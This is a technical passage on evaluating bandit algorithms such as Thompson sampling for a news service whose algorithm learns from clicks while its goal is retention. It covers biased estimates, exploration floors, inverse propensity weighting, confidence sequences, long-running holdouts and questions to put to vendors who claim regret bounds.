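These error rates are for tests on the reward the algorithm uses. The news service adapts to clicks but wants to test retention, so its retention estimates are biased only insofar as retention is correlated with clicks. Under layout 2, 22 per cent of clickers and 6 per cent of other visitors stay, a difference of 0.16. If bad luck made the layout's average click rate 0.045 too low, its average retention rate would be only 0.16 · 0.045, or about 0.007, too low.

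Changes over time can do more damage. Suppose layouts 1 and 2 are equally good, but 10 per cent of the first 10,000 visitors stay and only 5 per cent of later ones do. Thompson sampling makes about 1,500 of its 1,870 plays of layout 2 in those first 10,000 rounds. The average retention rate would be about 9.0 per cent for layout 2 and 5.4 per cent for layout 1, so layout 2 would wrongly appear much better.

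### Methods that remain valid

The simplest remedy is to compare only the rounds that the floor assigned at random. Earlier clicks did not influence these assignments, and every layout had the same chance in every week, so ordinary averages are unbiased. However, this comparison leaves out the other 90 per cent of the data.

To use the whole log, the service can apply inverse propensity weighting with the logged probabilities p_a. The floor on these probabilities ensures that no weight exceeds 30. Without it, the probability of layout 2 soon falls to about 0.04 per cent, and a single retained visitor who saw that layout then counts 2,500 times.

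The high false-positive rate in the table shows that weighting alone does not make a test reliable. In the simulations of *Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data* (2021), unweighted intervals from Thompson sampling missed the true value too often, even in longer runs, while intervals with specially designed adaptive weights had reliable coverage. But *Efficient Inference Without Trading-off Regret in Bandits* (2021) found that one adaptive weighting method failed to control false positives in small samples, and that another method, which analysed the data batch by batch, had less than 10 per cent power with batches of three.

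Han proved that, in long runs of Thompson sampling with normal draws, ordinary confidence intervals are valid for a suboptimal arm or a unique best arm, but not for arms that tie for best. In *Stable Thompson Sampling*, Halder, Pan and Khamaru (2025) change the algorithm by widening the posterior by a logarithmic factor. This makes ordinary intervals valid in long runs but raises regret by a logarithmic factor. Both results apply to the reward the algorithm learns from, so an operator can't assume they also hold for retention.

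A monitoring team also checks the results repeatedly. An ordinary 95 per cent interval has a 5 per cent chance of missing the true value at one sample size chosen in advance. If the team checks at ten equally spaced points and acts on the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 19 per cent.

A confidence sequence, which PP-LUCB uses, avoids this problem. With a probability of at least 95 per cent, the intervals for all sample sizes contain the true value, so the team can check every day and stop whenever it likes. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) builds such sequences from logged probabilities while the algorithm is still learning. The method works with Thompson sampling, which always gives every arm some chance, if the operator can calculate the probability of each choice. It does not work with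 deterministic algorithms such as UCB1, which give every arm but the chosen one a probability of zero.

The extra protection requires more data. A common form of confidence sequence is about one and a half times as wide as an ordinary interval at the sample size the operator tunes it for. To distinguish 0.04 from 0.10 with 80 per cent power, the service would need about 540 users per arm instead of 280.

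Liang and Bojinov tested their design over 10,000 rounds with two arms. When the arms differed, intervals from ordinary Thompson sampling missed the true difference too often, and many never excluded zero. With the extra random rounds, the intervals had the right coverage and excluded zero much sooner, while the average reward quickly approached that of the ordinary bandit. These tests measured the reward itself, and outcomes arrived immediately.

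### A holdout on the old policy

An exploration floor shows which arm is better, but not whether the bandit as a whole is better than the system it replaced. To measure that, the service can keep a random 5 per cent of visitors on the old policy, say layout 3, for as long as the bandit runs. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) describes long-running holdouts, groups of users who never receive new features, as common in online experiments. The service has to assign policies by user, so that a returning visitor always gets the same one and slow effects can build up.

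With the original rates and a 10 per cent floor, the bandit would retain about 4.3 per cent of its visitors and the holdout 8 per cent. The service would need about 850 holdout visitors to detect this difference with a confidence sequence, and would have them after about 17,000 arrivals. If layout 1 instead retained 12 per cent, the service would retain about 200 fewer visitors over 100,000 rounds because of the holdout.

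A holdout comparison does not measure harm that reaches both groups equally. If publishers respond to the bandit by writing misleading headlines, holdout visitors see those headlines too, and the comparison understates the damage. To detect this harm, the service would also have to compare retention with its level before launch, or run the two policies in separate regions with different publishers.

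### How long to wait

The earliest trustworthy result comes once the holdout visitors have enrolled and their outcomes have been observed. A service with 1,000 visitors a day enrols 850 holdout visitors by day 17 and can measure their 60-day retention by day 77.

An early signal can reveal a wrong reward sooner. With the first-week return rates given earlier (5, 20 and 15 per cent), the holdout's advantage would be detectable on about day 12. Returning to layout 3 then, instead of on day 77, would retain about 2,300 more visitors. However, the early signal can't rule out a wrong reward, because it misses later losses such as those of layout 5.

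Even sixty days may be too short. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts, most of them from online platforms. The participants thought effects rarely change sign over time. The paper cites an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments in which the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95 per cent of cases.

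The exceptions include the kind of error that a click reward encourages. Facebook weakened the content-quality terms in its ranking for a random group of users, and weakening the terms against clickbait and ad-filled pages had the largest effect. These users were more active by most measures after one month but less active after two years. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks but above that of a holdout group after three months. The 95 per cent figure may also be too optimistic for a bandit, because a bandit favours the arms with the highest short-term reward.

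The size of an effect can change even when its sign does not. Workshop participants said that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily active users takes about a month to reach half its long-run size. If the effect approaches that size exponentially, a two-week test shows about 28 per cent of the long-run effect and a 60-day test about 75 per cent. The news service should therefore base its first decision on 60-day retention, but keep the holdout for at least a year.

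### The operating routine

For every round, the system should log

- the time, the user, the context and the arms on offer;
- the probability of each arm, and whether the choice came from the algorithm, the floor or the holdout;
- the arm shown, the proxy reward, and the versions of the reward and the model;
- the target outcome, the date it became final and the reason if it is missing.

The system must store the probabilities when it makes each choice, because later updates to the posterior make them hard to reconstruct. All retention comparisons should exclude visitors who arrived less than 60 days ago, because counting them as lost would penalise whichever layout was chosen most often in that period.

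The operator should write down the schedule and triggers before launch. The news service might use the following, with a confidence sequence for each comparison.

| Comparison | Data | Check | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-week returns, bandit against holdout | Visitors at least 7 days old | Daily | Whole interval below zero | Return to layout 3 until retention results arrive |
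| 60-day retention, each layout against layout 3 | Floor rounds at least 60 days old | Weekly | Whole interval below zero | Remove that layout |
| 60-day retention, bandit against holdout | Visitors at least 60 days old | Weekly | Whole interval below zero | Return to layout 3 and replace the reward |
| 60-day retention, bandit against holdout | The same | On a fixed date | Interval still includes a loss above 0.01 | Cap the bandit's share of visitors |

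Without the last row, a lack of evidence would let the bandit continue indefinitely. An operator running several comparisons at once should also divide the permitted false-alarm rate among them.

Waudby-Smith and colleagues discuss the same idea for launches. Under "gated deployment", an operator switches to a new policy as soon as a confidence sequence shows that it beats the current one. Lee and colleagues recommend monitoring the target outcome and keeping the existing policy as a fallback. A service that falls back should keep a small random test running, or it will have no data for choosing a better reward.

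### Questions for a reviewer

Someone who has to judge a system with a "proven regret bound" can ask four questions.

1. **Regret in which reward?** The answer should name the exact field from which the algorithm learns. If that field records clicks, a claim about retention needs separate support, such as evidence that both rewards have the same best arm and a limit on the ratio of their gaps.

2. **Against which comparator?** The standard bounds compare the algorithm with the best arm on offer, so regret can be low when every arm is poor. Other comparators are easier to match. *Power Constrained Bandits* (2020) measures regret against an ideal policy that must also keep exploring, so a system can do well by that measure while its loss against the best single arm grows in every round. The reviewer should also ask how the system compares with the policy it replaced.

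3. **Under which assumptions?** The vendor should be able to say whether rewards arrive immediately, whether the arms' means stay fixed, where the prior came from and whether the model can represent the true means. The deployed system must also match the one in the theorem, since an exploration floor or a delay changes the bound. It helps to ask for the bound as a number at the actual traffic level, because some bounds exceed the largest possible loss.

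4. **What is the evidence on the target?** A useful answer gives each arm's target mean with an interval, the number of randomly assigned users behind it and the date on which their outcomes became final. If the vendor reports no significant difference, the reviewer should ask what difference the test could have found. With Thompson sampling's 450 plays of layout 3, for instance, the service could reliably detect only a retention gap of about 0.036 or more, which is nearly half of that layout's retention rate.
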